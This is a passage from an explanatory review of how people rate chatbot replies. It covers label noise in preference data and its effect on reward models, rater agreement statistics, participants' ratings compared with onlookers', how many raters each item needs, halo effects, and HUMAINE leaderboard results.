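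The view may well be correct, but the 91 per cent figure is weak evidence for it. A person who fails to notice a swap may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they picked. Participants had no stake in either reply, saw 20 pairs in a row, and had no reason to expect a swap. Someone who missed the swap could still prefer the reply they first chose whenever they saw both together. To show that the preference itself was unstable, Wu would have had to present both replies again and ask participants to choose.

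The experiment also swapped the replies only after people had clicked, when the platform had already recorded their original choice correctly. Wu argues that whether people who kept quiet had secretly noticed the swap makes no difference to training, because a platform records the same corrupted label either way. But the swap didn't corrupt the recorded label, and ordinary rating platforms don't swap replies after a choice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any share of preference labels is wrong.

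Wu's study, like the one by Zhao and colleagues, undermines the practice of asking raters for reasons as a check on their choices. A more direct sign of trouble in Wu's data is that participants' original choices, made before any deception, matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time.

### How mislabelled pairs affect a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu measured the effect of labels that really are wrong. The Anthropic dataset has 160,800 training pairs, each with one reply marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Wu reversed the marks on a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the pairs and trained two reward models on the results, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. Both are much smaller than current chatbots. Wu then tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

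Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, or how often it gives the chosen reply the higher score. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 of a percentage point, and the smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61 per cent even with 30 per cent reversed. The margin, or the average gap between the two scores, shrank much faster. Wu estimates that reversing 16 per cent of the labels would halve the margin for the smaller model, and reversing 33 per cent would halve it for the larger.

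Reversed labels can shrink the margin between two replies without changing which one ranks higher. The training method treats the gap between the replies' scores as the log-odds that people will pick one over the other. If 90 per cent of raters prefer reply A and one label in five is reversed at random, A's share falls to 74 per cent and the log-odds fall from 2.2 to about 1.05. A still ranks higher, and the margin should be smaller because the labels carry less information.

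Wu therefore tested whether the weakened models could still select good replies. A chatbot wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the highest-scoring replies from groups of different sizes. Wu then scored the selections with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of selecting shrank as more labels were reversed, and disappeared when 50 per cent were reversed. Yet every weakened model gave its own selections higher scores as the groups grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu did not check whether people would have noticed the difference in quality.

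The harm from wrong labels depends heavily on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels, all on pairs whose replies scored close together, the reward signal almost vanished. Reversing the same number on clear-cut pairs left it largely intact. People are presumably also most likely to contradict themselves on close pairs, as the three-day repeat test suggests. Experiments that reverse labels at random may therefore understate the harm that real raters' errors do.

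The one-in-five error rate from the repeat test can't be compared directly with Wu's thresholds of 16 and 33 per cent, so it doesn't show that reward models are already in trouble. Wu's unaltered labels came from people and already contained their mistakes. The thresholds apply only to errors added on top of those.

### Order, wording and anchoring

Three features of the rating task can change a person's rating even when the chatbots' replies stay the same. The order of the options is the easiest to correct. Wu cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

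The effect can be much smaller when the options really differ. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, people preferred the first reply in 43 per cent of cases and the second in 37 per cent. But the first replies also scored higher when people rated each reply separately, with 23 per cent getting a 5 against 16 per cent of the second replies. The first replies were probably slightly better. Without the separate scores, the preference figures could have been mistaken for a bias towards whichever reply came first.

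The usual remedy is to randomise which reply appears on which side, as Wu did. Position then favours each chatbot equally often, so its effect cancels out over many ratings. Position can still affect the result of an individual rating, so a researcher who cares about single items needs to show some pairs in both orders, as Qiu and colleagues did with their repeats.

Qiu and colleagues' study also shows how much a question's wording can matter. They edited three pairs of replies so that the two replies in each pair had different content but the same kinds of headings, bullet points, openings and closings. On average, the eight raters scored the replies' overall similarity at 2.4 out of 5, their similarity in meaning at 2.1, and their similarity in form at 3.9. If raters are asked only whether two replies are "similar", their answers mix judgments of meaning and form in unknown proportions.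 Asking which reply is "better" presumably has the same problem.

Naming and defining the quality to be rated doesn't always produce agreement. Compared with overall similarity, raters in the main part of the study agreed much more about form but slightly less about meaning. Counting bullet points takes less interpretation than deciding whether two pieces of advice mean the same thing.

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier number on a later judgement. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Those people were estimating a fact they didn't know, so the size of the effect may be different for chatbot ratings. But a rater who has just given a reply 5 for relevance also has a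 number in mind when she scores its warmth.

Researchers can limit anchoring by hiding earlier answers from raters and giving them time to forget those answers. Qiu and colleagues waited a day before asking about meaning and form, and told raters not to anchor on their first scores. In ABC-Eval, workers scored the eight qualities in random order so that the same quality didn't always come first, though one score could still influence the next.

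None of these measures helps when a person finds two replies nearly equal. For such pairs, a researcher can record how strongly the person prefers one reply, as well as which one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* recorded this and tested its models only on the strong preferences, because the slight ones were less consistent. That left 291 of the 673 pairs in which people had preferred one reply. The remaining labels are probably more trustworthy, but a test built from them can't show whether a reward model can judge between nearly equal replies, which two good chatbots will often produce.

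Wu suggests asking raters how confident they are, checking whether their choices are consistent with one another, and having them state their criteria before they choose. A developer could also show raters a tenth of their pairs again a few days later. With thousands of repeats instead of 75, the developer could estimate how often its own raters contradict themselves and for which kinds of reply.

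## How far raters agree with each other and with the person in the conversation

Showing raters some of the same pairs twice measures how consistent each person is. Measuring whether raters agree with each other requires at least two people to judge the same replies. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to misread because two people choosing between replies at random would still agree about half the time.

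### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa takes account of the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater picked each option as often as before but ignored the replies. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

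Suppose two raters each pick the left-hand reply half the time and agree on 63 per cent of pairs. By chance, they would both pick the left-hand reply in 25 per cent of pairs and the right-hand one in another 25 per cent, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.26, which puts their agreement about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

Raters with much higher raw agreement can have a lower kappa. Suppose two people compare chatbot A with a much weaker chatbot B. Each picks A in 90 per cent of pairs, and they agree on 85 per cent. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Over 200 pairs, each rater would pick B 20 times, but both would pick it in only 5 pairs. They may well be right that A is the better chatbot, but the low kappa means they seldom agree on which pairs B wins.

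Kappa in this form compares two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha works with any number, even if some raters skipped some items. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 and 0 mean the same as for kappa. It can also count scores that are closer together as a smaller disagreement. In the version for scores with equal steps, the penalty is the square of the difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

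Researchers who collect scores may instead report an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between conversations rather than between raters. If the variance is 0.5 between conversations and 1.0 among people scoring the same conversation, the intraclass correlation for one rater is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. Averaging the scores of three raters cuts the variance due to raters to a third, which raises the correlation to 0.6. Some papers report the value for one rater and others the value for the average, so 0.6 could mean that individual raters are fairly consistent or that the scores of three inconsistent raters were averaged.

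### What a majority of five adds

Combined ratings can be fairly dependable even when two raters often disagree, provided enough people judge each item. Teams commonly collect three to five answers per item and combine them into one, according to Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Suppose each rater independently has a 75.5 per cent chance of picking the reply that most people prefer in every pair. Two raters agree if both pick it or both miss it, so they will agree 63 per cent of the time (0.755² + 0.245²). But at least three raters out of five will pick it about 90 per cent of the time.

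That 90 per cent is the chance of finding the more popular reply, which may not be the better one. Suppose raters all tend to favour sympathetic openings, and in 30 per cent of pairs the reply with the sympathetic opening is worse by the definition they were meant to use. In those pairs, each rater has only a 24.5 per cent chance of picking the better reply. Two raters still agree 63 per cent of the time, because the agreement rate is the same whichever reply they tend to favour. But a majority of five picks the better reply in only about 10 per cent of those pairs, and in 66 per cent of all pairs. Adding more raters could not raise that overall figure above 70 per cent.

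### Published agreement on overall preference

The agreement figure usually quoted for the dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 is 63 per cent. Wu later reused the dataset, as did Dsouza and Kovatchev. The 63 per cent result is old, but Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters reached only 59 per cent agreement on the same material.

For *AttuneBench*, a benchmark of emotional intelligence, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had 11 American adults hold 200 text conversations with unnamed chatbots on topics such as money, friends and family. At each turn, the participant compared three replies: one the chatbot had written during the conversation, one it had written after learning what the participant would have preferred, and one the participant had drafted. Three outside annotators later read seven of the conversations and tried to predict the participants' choices. On average, two annotators made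 the same prediction in 57.6 per cent of comparisons, and kappa for the three pairs was −0.02, 0.21 and 0.23.

Agreement was much higher in *TaP*, a Chinese study by Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025). Three PhD students with research interests in computer science judged 300 pairs of replies to questions based on university subjects, with ties allowed. Any two of them agreed on between 76.67 and 80 per cent of pairs, above the 60 to 75 per cent that Jin and colleagues say earlier work commonly reports.

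| Study | Task | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset (2022) | choose the better reply | 63% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, same dataset | choose the better reply, or neither | 59% |
| Lubrano and colleagues | predict which reply the participant chose | 57.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | choose the better reply, or a tie | 76.67–80% |

The PhD students rated replies that were easier to tell apart, so the gap doesn't show that they were better raters. Jin and colleagues had 65 models, from very small ones to some of the largest then available, answer each question. They sorted the answers into five groups by similarity and took one from each, always including GPT-4's. The students therefore often compared a strong answer with a very different and possibly wrong one. In AttuneBench, two of the three replies came from the same chatbot, and the participant could borrow ideas from both when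 drafting the third.

How often raters agree can depend heavily on how close the replies are. If a pair is clear-cut, with 95 per cent of people preferring the same reply, two raters will agree about 90 per cent of the time. If it is close, with people split 60 to 40, they will agree only 52 per cent of the time. A study would therefore find 79 per cent agreement if 70 per cent of its pairs were clear-cut and the rest close, but 64 per cent if only 30 per cent were clear-cut. This makes an agreement figure hard to interpret unless the researchers also say how they chose the pairs.

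Academic questions often have a right answer, while many of the AttuneBench comparisons asked which reply felt more supportive or better matched what the participant needed. The AttuneBench annotators were also predicting the participant's choice, so two annotators with identical tastes could disagree because they had formed different impressions of her. Their low agreement therefore doesn't directly measure how much people's own preferences differ, and seven conversations are too few to give a precise figure.

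Jin and colleagues also had six AI models judge the same pairs. The models agreed with each other about 90 to 96 per cent of the time, more than the students did. The researchers take the models' agreement with the students as evidence that AI judgements reliably reflect human preferences. One student matched an AI model on 90.33 per cent of pairs, but matched the other two students on only about 79 and 80 per cent. Models trained on similar text may also share biases, which would raise their agreement with each other without making them better at predicting what people like.

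### Onlookers' ratings against the participant's

Two outside raters can agree with each other and still misjudge how a conversation felt to the person in it. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) compared the two points of view. They collected 314 text conversations between online workers and either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. In half, the worker described an emotional experience, and in the other half, the worker asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano. The workers then scored the conversation from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how much they liked it and how closely the chatbot's way of speaking resembled their own. For 96 conversations, three outside raters answered the same questions as if they had been the worker, and the researchers averaged their scores.

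One participant told the chatbot about an exciting move out west and rated the conversation 1 out of 5 for preference, while the onlookers' average was 3.67. Yet the participant and the onlookers both gave the chatbot a 4 for understanding the participant's feelings.

Participants and onlookers often rated the same conversation differently. The correlation between their preference scores was 0.14 for emotional conversations and 0.35 for informational ones, where 1 would mean that they ranked the conversations identically. For their ratings of style similarity, the correlation was −0.28 for emotional conversations and 0.01 for informational ones. Numaya and colleagues conclude that participants and onlookers perceive style differently, and suggest that participants make quick, all-or-nothing judgements about whether a chatbot talks like them.

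The onlookers also hardly agreed among themselves. Their alpha was 0.20 and 0.11 for preference, and −0.07 and 0.09 for style. Such inconsistency limits how strongly their ratings can correlate with the participant's. If individual onlookers have an alpha of 0.20, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.43, and its correlation with a perfectly reliable participant rating should be no higher than about 0.65. For style, the onlookers had almost no shared opinion to compare with the participant's. The low correlations are good evidence that these onlookers couldn't stand in for the participants, but weak evidence that onlookers share a distinct view of their own.

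Finch and colleagues' study of evaluator groups allows a fairer comparison, because it reports agreement both within and between groups. Paid crowdworkers scoring the overall quality of whole dialogues agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.29, and with the students who had held the conversations at 0.23. Eight students from the same university who had only read the transcripts agreed with the participants at 0.28. On these figures, not having been in the conversation added little to the usual disagreement between two people. It seemed to add more in pairwise comparisons, where crowdworkers agreed with each other at 0.47 but with the participants at only 0.16. The chatbots dated from 2021 or earlier, and their mistakes were probably easier for an outsider to see than those of current chatbots.

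The AttuneBench pilot suggests that onlookers can miss what a person wants from a conversation. Its annotators predicted the participants' choices correctly in 50, 63.1 and 72.2 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would have scored about 50. They did far worse when asked what the participant had wanted, such as advice or a chance to vent. Their answers overlapped with the participants' by 7 to 19 per cent, though Lubrano and colleagues caution that the annotators may have ticked too few options. In the quarrel example, someone who doesn't know whether the woman wanted comfort or a plan has little basis for saying which reply suited her. Some of the annotators' errors could also have arisen because, unlike the participants, they didn't know which of the three replies the participants had written themselves.

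Annotators agreed more on narrower questions. When they predicted whether the participant would want a reply to do something specific, such as validate her feelings or repeat advice she had already heard, they gave the same answer 74.6 per cent of the time, with kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.38 and 0.51.

By chance, one of the annotators had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, he predicted his own earlier choices correctly in 60 per cent of comparisons, slightly below his average for other people's conversations. He also failed to reproduce his rating of how well the chatbot had suited him. One conversation can't establish a rate, but it suggests that participants' ratings, which studies like this treat as the correct answer, are inconsistent over time.

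Onlookers may still be useful for judging which chatbot people like more on average. Finch and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 15 chatbots in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. Average ratings from the public, who had talked to the chatbots, correlated at 0.93 with average ratings from Amazon employees. Those conversations were with a voice assistant, and the chatbots may have varied more in quality than today's do. But averaging over many conversations cancels out much of the disagreement about individual ones, so raters who often disagree about a dialogue can still agree about which chatbots are better.

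### Experts and lay raters

Hiring experts may raise agreement. In the evaluator-group study, three chatbot developers agreed with each other on overall quality at an alpha of 0.61, compared with 0.29 for the crowdworkers. The developers had all worked on the same university chatbot, though not on the ones they were rating, so they may have learned a common standard there. Only 25 dialogues had scores from two developers, so the 0.61 is imprecise.

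The developers also saw larger differences between the chatbots than the other groups did. Finch and colleagues therefore advise against using developers to predict how ordinary people would rate a chatbot. An expert may notice a contradiction that most users would miss. A team needs such an expert to fix contradictions, but the expert's low score could mislead the team about whether users will be satisfied.

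Clinicians agreed much less in an early test of VERA-MH, an automated safety evaluation for chatbots used in mental health. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) asked 15 licensed mental health clinicians to rate simulated conversations between a chatbot and an AI model playing a person possibly at risk of suicide. At least three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, choosing between options such as "best practice", "missed opportunity" and "actively damaging". Two clinicians gave the same rating 48 per cent of the time on whether the chatbot had detected the risk, and 36 per cent on whether it had taken appropriate action. Across all five dimensions, their ratings differed 57 per cent of the time.

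The 43 per cent agreement may be no better than chance. Of the four options left after the researchers merged two of the original five, the clinicians chose "best practice" 46 per cent of the time and "actively damaging" 7 per cent. Depending on how the remaining 47 per cent divided between the other two options, chance alone would produce matches roughly 33 to 44 per cent of the time. That puts kappa between about 0 and 0.15.

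Belli and colleagues blame limited training and a rubric, or scoring guide, that didn't separate the options clearly, and they planned to improve both. These explanations are plausible, since two clinicians might agree that a chatbot should have asked a more direct question but disagree on whether to call that neutral or a missed opportunity. Experts may do much better with more practice and a good rubric, but the result shows that a professional licence alone doesn't ensure that they rate by the same standard.

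The same test shows why raw agreement can mislead. An AI judge matched individual clinicians between 41 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the dimension, so it appeared to agree with them more than they agreed with each other. But it rated the chatbot's behaviour "best practice" 88 per cent of the time and never rated it damaging. A judge that gave every conversation the top rating would have matched the clinicians 46 per cent of the time.

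### Whether disagreement is error or taste

When two raters choose different replies, researchers can treat the disagreement as error or as a real difference in preference. Keeping only the majority vote in effect treats it as error, because it discards the minority's answers. Pandita and colleagues describe a growing body of work against this practice, especially for sensitive subjects such as hate speech, where people's backgrounds may give them good reasons to disagree.

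Agreement figures can't settle the matter, because quite different situations can produce the same figure. The table gives three simplified explanations for 63 per cent agreement. For each, the last two columns show what we would see if the same person judged the same pairs again, and if two separate panels of five people voted on them.

| Explanation | Two people agree | One person repeats a choice | Two panels of five agree |
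|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness: everyone prefers the same reply but misses it 24.5% of the time | 63% | 63% | 82% |
| Taste: everyone has a settled favourite, and 75.5% of people share it | 63% | 100% | 82% |
| Close calls: people all agree on 26% of pairs and choose at random on the rest | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Asking the same people again would distinguish taste from carelessness, since people with settled tastes would give the same ratings. A second panel would distinguish carelessness from close calls, because voting corrects scattered mistakes but can't identify a favourite when there isn't one. Real ratings surely mix all three, so a researcher would have to estimate how much each contributes.

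Following each rater over many pairs would also help separate taste from carelessness. If disagreement reflects taste, a rater who prefers a plan to comfort for the user who had a quarrel should tend to prefer a plan for another user who has lost a job. Careless errors would show no such pattern. This analysis requires an anonymous code for each rater, which Pandita and colleagues say standard evaluations often lack.

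The evidence is mixed on how much of the disagreement between raters comes from differences in taste. In the three-day repeat test, people chose the same reply again 68 per cent of the time, barely above the 63 per cent agreement between different people on Anthropic's dataset. That would suggest taste explains rather little, but the two figures come from different people judging different replies. Qiu and colleagues' eight raters agreed with themselves much more than with each other, as expected if tastes differ, but they were judging how similar two replies were rather than which was better. To settle the question for preference, a study would need to collect both repeated choices by the same people and choices by different people on the same pairs.

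### How many raters each item needs

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could have 1,000 items rated once each or 100 items rated ten times each. Researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this choice by simulating two AI models from real human ratings. They made one model worse by a small, known amount and checked how many ratings it took to detect the difference reliably.

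A Google study of five datasets, which covered toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensive content, found that three to five raters per item were often too few. Reliable comparisons that captured the range of opinion generally took more than ten, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they were divided well between items and raters per item.

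Five raters may be too few. If 60 per cent of all users prefer reply A, a majority of five will pick B about 32 per cent of the time. Five raters also show only very roughly how divided people are, because a vote of three to two is quite likely whether users are split evenly or favour one reply by seven to three.

The best way to split a rating budget between items and raters depends on what the team wants to measure. The Decoder reports that a team checking only whether a model matches the majority's answer should have a few people rate each of many items, since extra raters seldom change which answer is most common. Measuring how closely a model reproduces the whole spread of opinion requires fewer items and many more raters per item.

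The follow-up by Pandita and colleagues complicates this advice. They resampled real ratings and allowed for the fact that one person usually rates many items. A harsh rater is harsh on all of them, so twenty ratings from that person carry less information than one rating each from twenty people. In one simulation, they altered 30 per cent of the worse model's answers at random. The table gives the smallest budget they tried that reliably identified the worse model, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result within that budget.

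| Material | What they measured | Total ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations rated for safety | match with the majority answer | 5,000 | 40 |
| Chatbot conversations rated for safety | average distance from the spread of answers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Comments rated for toxicity | match with the majority answer | 2,500 | 1 |
| Comments rated for toxicity | average distance from the spread of answers | 1,000 | 20 |

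Matches with the majority were best measured with one rater per item for toxic comments, as the simple advice implies, but with 40 for the safety of chatbot conversations. The right number depends on the material as well as the measure, so a team needs some trial data of its own to find it. Ignoring who gave which rating also made the toxicity data look far more informative than it was, so that 500 ratings seemed enough to measure matches with the majority, rather than the 2,500 in the table.

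Other studies are similarly divided over whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets and found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommended the opposite for ranking machine translation systems. It found that rankings were consistently more stable when raters judged a set of documents once each than when they judged half as many twice. But it compared only one and two ratings per document, so we can't infer from it how ten or more would perform.

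The Google and Rochester simulations didn't involve choosing the better of two chatbot replies, so their exact numbers may not carry over to preference ratings, but the trade-off between rating more items and having more raters per item should. A team that wants to know which of two chatbots wins more often can use a few raters per conversation across many conversations, because errors on single items will partly cancel out. Finding out whether a sympathetic style divides users requires many people to rate the same replies. If only five raters judge a pair and each must choose one reply, they can't tie, so the vote will always produce a winner even when users as a whole are evenly split.

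## Which qualities of a conversation raters can tell apart

Someone comparing the two replies about the quarrel could give each one separate scores for warmth, attentiveness and trustworthiness. Separate scores are useful only if people can judge each quality reliably and if the score for warmth, for example, adds information to the score for overall quality. Ten people might disagree about a chatbot's rapport with its user, or they might agree closely only because they all liked the conversation and scored every quality highly.

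### Eighteen qualities from one transcript

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, asked people to rate conversations they had not taken part in. Each conversation was rated on 18 qualities from CRS-Que, a questionnaire about people's experience of recommendation chatbots. The 200 dialogues came from ReDial, a collection of text conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and the raters were 124 native English speakers recruited on Prolific. Each rater read ten dialogues, imagined being the person who wanted a film, and responded to one statement per quality on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

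One dialogue in each batch of ten was deliberately bad. Müller and colleagues removed seven people who failed to notice this, missed attention checks or finished implausibly fast. That left 1,053 sets of ratings, or about five per dialogue. The median participant took 23 minutes, or less than eight seconds per rating, including reading time.

The table shows seven of the 18 qualities. Reliability here, like the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between dialogues. The last column is calculated from the first.

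| Quality | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the average of about five | Raters needed to reach 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 | 9 |
| Attentiveness | 0.25 | 0.63 | 9 |
| Adaptability | 0.24 | 0.62 | 10 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

The single-rater figures are uncertain by about 0.06 or 0.07 either way, by a standard approximation, so the gap between accuracy and humanness is too wide to be due to chance, but the gap between rapport and humanness could easily be. Müller and colleagues conclude that people judge practical qualities more reliably than social ones. That holds for rapport and humanness, but two other social qualities, attentiveness and adaptability, came close to accuracy. This might be expected, since a reader can check both against the text.

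### Separating strict raters from poor dialogues

If a dialogue gets a 2 for rapport, the recommender may have been cold, or the rater may give nearly everyone a 2. Müller and colleagues separated these possibilities with a model that treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the dialogue + effect of the rater + leftover error

The model can estimate both effects because each person rated nine of the 200 dialogues and several people rated each dialogue. If Anna gives 2s to dialogues that other people score at 4, the model attributes her low scores to strictness. It attributes low scores to the dialogue when even generous raters give them. The reliability of one rater is the variance due to dialogues divided by the total variance due to dialogues, raters and leftover error.

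Müller and colleagues also tried a simpler model that counts differences in raters' strictness as error instead of estimating them. It gave a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. They say this happened because differences in strictness obscured differences between dialogues.

That explanation doesn't fit their formulas. Both models count differences in strictness against reliability, so their estimates should be similar, but they were only for transparency (0.22 in both). Krippendorff's alpha also counts a strict rater's lower scores as disagreement, yet it was 0.28 for accuracy. The zeros seem more likely to come from a fault in fitting the simpler model than from how the raters scored. The figures in the table are more believable because alpha, calculated separately, closely matches them.

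### How many raters a quality needs

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* ratings from *r*, the reliability of one:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For accuracy, a single rater's reliability (*r*) is 0.30, so the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 5 × 0.30 / (1 + 4 × 0.30) = 0.68. The study's figure is 0.69 because its dialogues had slightly more than five raters on average. For humanness, *r* is 0.12, and the same formula gives 0.41 for five raters.

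Müller and colleagues follow a common guideline that calls reliability poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75 and good above that. Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a target *R*:

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

With a target of 0.75, this comes to 0.525 / 0.075, or 7 raters, for accuracy, and 0.66 / 0.03, or 22 raters, for humanness. A team that hires five raters for every quality will therefore get fairly reliable scores for accuracy but unreliable ones for humanness and rapport.

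Using 22 raters per dialogue may be affordable. At the study's rate of £3.75 for a batch with nine usable dialogues, 22 ratings for each of 200 dialogues would cost about £1,830 before the platform's fees. But using that many raters won't remove a bias that most of them share, such as mistaking exclamation marks for rapport.

### Whether the pattern holds for chatbots

Both speakers in every ReDial dialogue were people, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most for humanness. If all the recommenders were about equally human, raters had little difference to detect, and reliability would have been low however perceptive they were. With a single-rater reliability of 0.12, differences between dialogues account for 0.12 of the variance in ratings and everything else for 0.88. If the variance in humanness were three times as large among a set of chatbots, and raters were exactly as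 noisy as before, reliability would rise to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.88), or 0.29, almost the same as for accuracy. So the study doesn't show that people are bad at judging how human a chatbot seems.

The CRSArena-Eval dataset provides a partial check with real systems. *FACE* (Joko and Hasibi, 2025) reports the results separately for each quality. The dataset contains 467 conversations between people and nine recommendation chatbots, taken from *CRS Arena* (2024), where users were mostly dissatisfied with the chatbots. A group of 109 raters who had not taken part in the conversations gave 20,962 ratings. The table compares their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with agreement in an earlier dataset, AB-ReDial, whose dialogues were between people.

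| Quality | Real chatbots | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a reply | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Overall impression | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Understanding the request | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Completing the task | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Making the user want to continue | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Suggesting something suitable early on | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Sparking interest in something new | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Agreement again varied widely between qualities. Raters agreed more on whether a reply was relevant than on whether it would make someone want to keep talking, which depends on the user's reaction. They also agreed poorly on whether the chatbot had suggested something suitable within the first three exchanges, although this seems like a factual question, perhaps because they had to guess too much about what the user liked. The dataset supports the broad pattern but can't confirm the low figures for warmth and rapport, because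 neither was among the seven qualities rated.

Agreement was higher for real chatbots on six of the seven qualities, possibly because the chatbots differed more in how well they worked. Joko and Hasibi also made raters pass a quiz on the definitions and dismissed those who often disagreed with experts on hidden test questions. Either difference could have raised agreement, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure the effect of switching from people to chatbots.

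### The halo effect

Trust ratings had nearly the same reliability as satisfaction ratings in the film study, but raters may not have judged the two separately. A rater who liked a conversation might agree with almost every favourable statement about it. This is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression determines their scores for specific qualities.

Müller and colleagues averaged the scores for each dialogue and measured how closely each pair of qualities rose and fell together. They then grouped the qualities with the strongest correlations:

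- Satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase
- Attentiveness, adaptability and the user's sense of control
- Accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency

These three groups were also related to one another, so 13 of the 18 scores largely reflected one overall judgment. Humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and interaction adequacy were each separate from the groups.

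Some of this overlap is probably real, because a recommender who understands what someone wants will tend to make more accurate and more useful suggestions. Even a rater with no halo effect would therefore give related scores. Differences between raters may also have raised the correlations. Each dialogue had only about five raters, so one that drew three generous raters by chance would get higher averages on every quality.

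Humanness and rapport may also look separate from the other qualities only because their scores were noisy, since noisy scores correlate weakly with anything. But novelty also correlated weakly with the other qualities, and its scores were as reliable as those for the user's sense of control, so noise can't explain every case. People could apparently judge whether a film suggestion was new to them separately from whether they liked the conversation.

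Something similar happens when people rate their own chats with AI. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a pilot for HUMAINE, the large comparison of chatbots. In the pilot, 514 Americans completed six everyday tasks, such as planning meals, each with a different model, and answered 30 questions about their experience. When the researchers tried to sort the answers into five underlying qualities, the estimated correlation between effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the answers gave no basis for treating the two as different. The researchers settled on four broader qualities, of which trust was relatively distinct.

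Müller and colleagues recommend that evaluators concentrate on a few stable scores, such as satisfaction and usefulness. Raters would then not have to answer what is in effect the same question 13 times. But this would be a poor way to study interactional qualities, since rapport would be among the first scores dropped. Müller and colleagues do suggest keeping some social qualities, which makes sense if evaluators also pay for enough raters.

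### HUMAINE's separate questions

In the main HUMAINE study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on each of the four qualities from the pilot: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted, and "trust, ethics and safety". The median conversation lasted six turns, and the whole task took about 15 minutes.

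Participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65 per cent of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10 per cent. In at least 55 per cent of comparisons, therefore, they chose an overall winner but no winner on trust. This is evidence against a complete halo effect. Participants usually did not call the model they preferred more trustworthy, at least when they could call a tie.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, came first on every question, but other models' ranks varied. Grok 3 came second for task performance and eighth for communication style. In Prolific's *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, an update covering 54 models, the Terra version of GPT-5.6 came 14th for task performance and 29th for communication style. The Luna version varied less, coming 33rd on three of the four qualities and 35th on the other. Prolific also says that ratings of trust and ethics still separate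 models far less than ratings on the other questions do.

Preferences varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Older people were also slightly more likely to call a tie when choosing the overall winner, at 12.5 per cent compared with 9.7 per cent for the youngest group.

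Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so small sampling errors could move them several places. But these errors would affect all three ways of dividing people, so the larger shifts between age groups probably reflect a real difference. An overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many older people vote.

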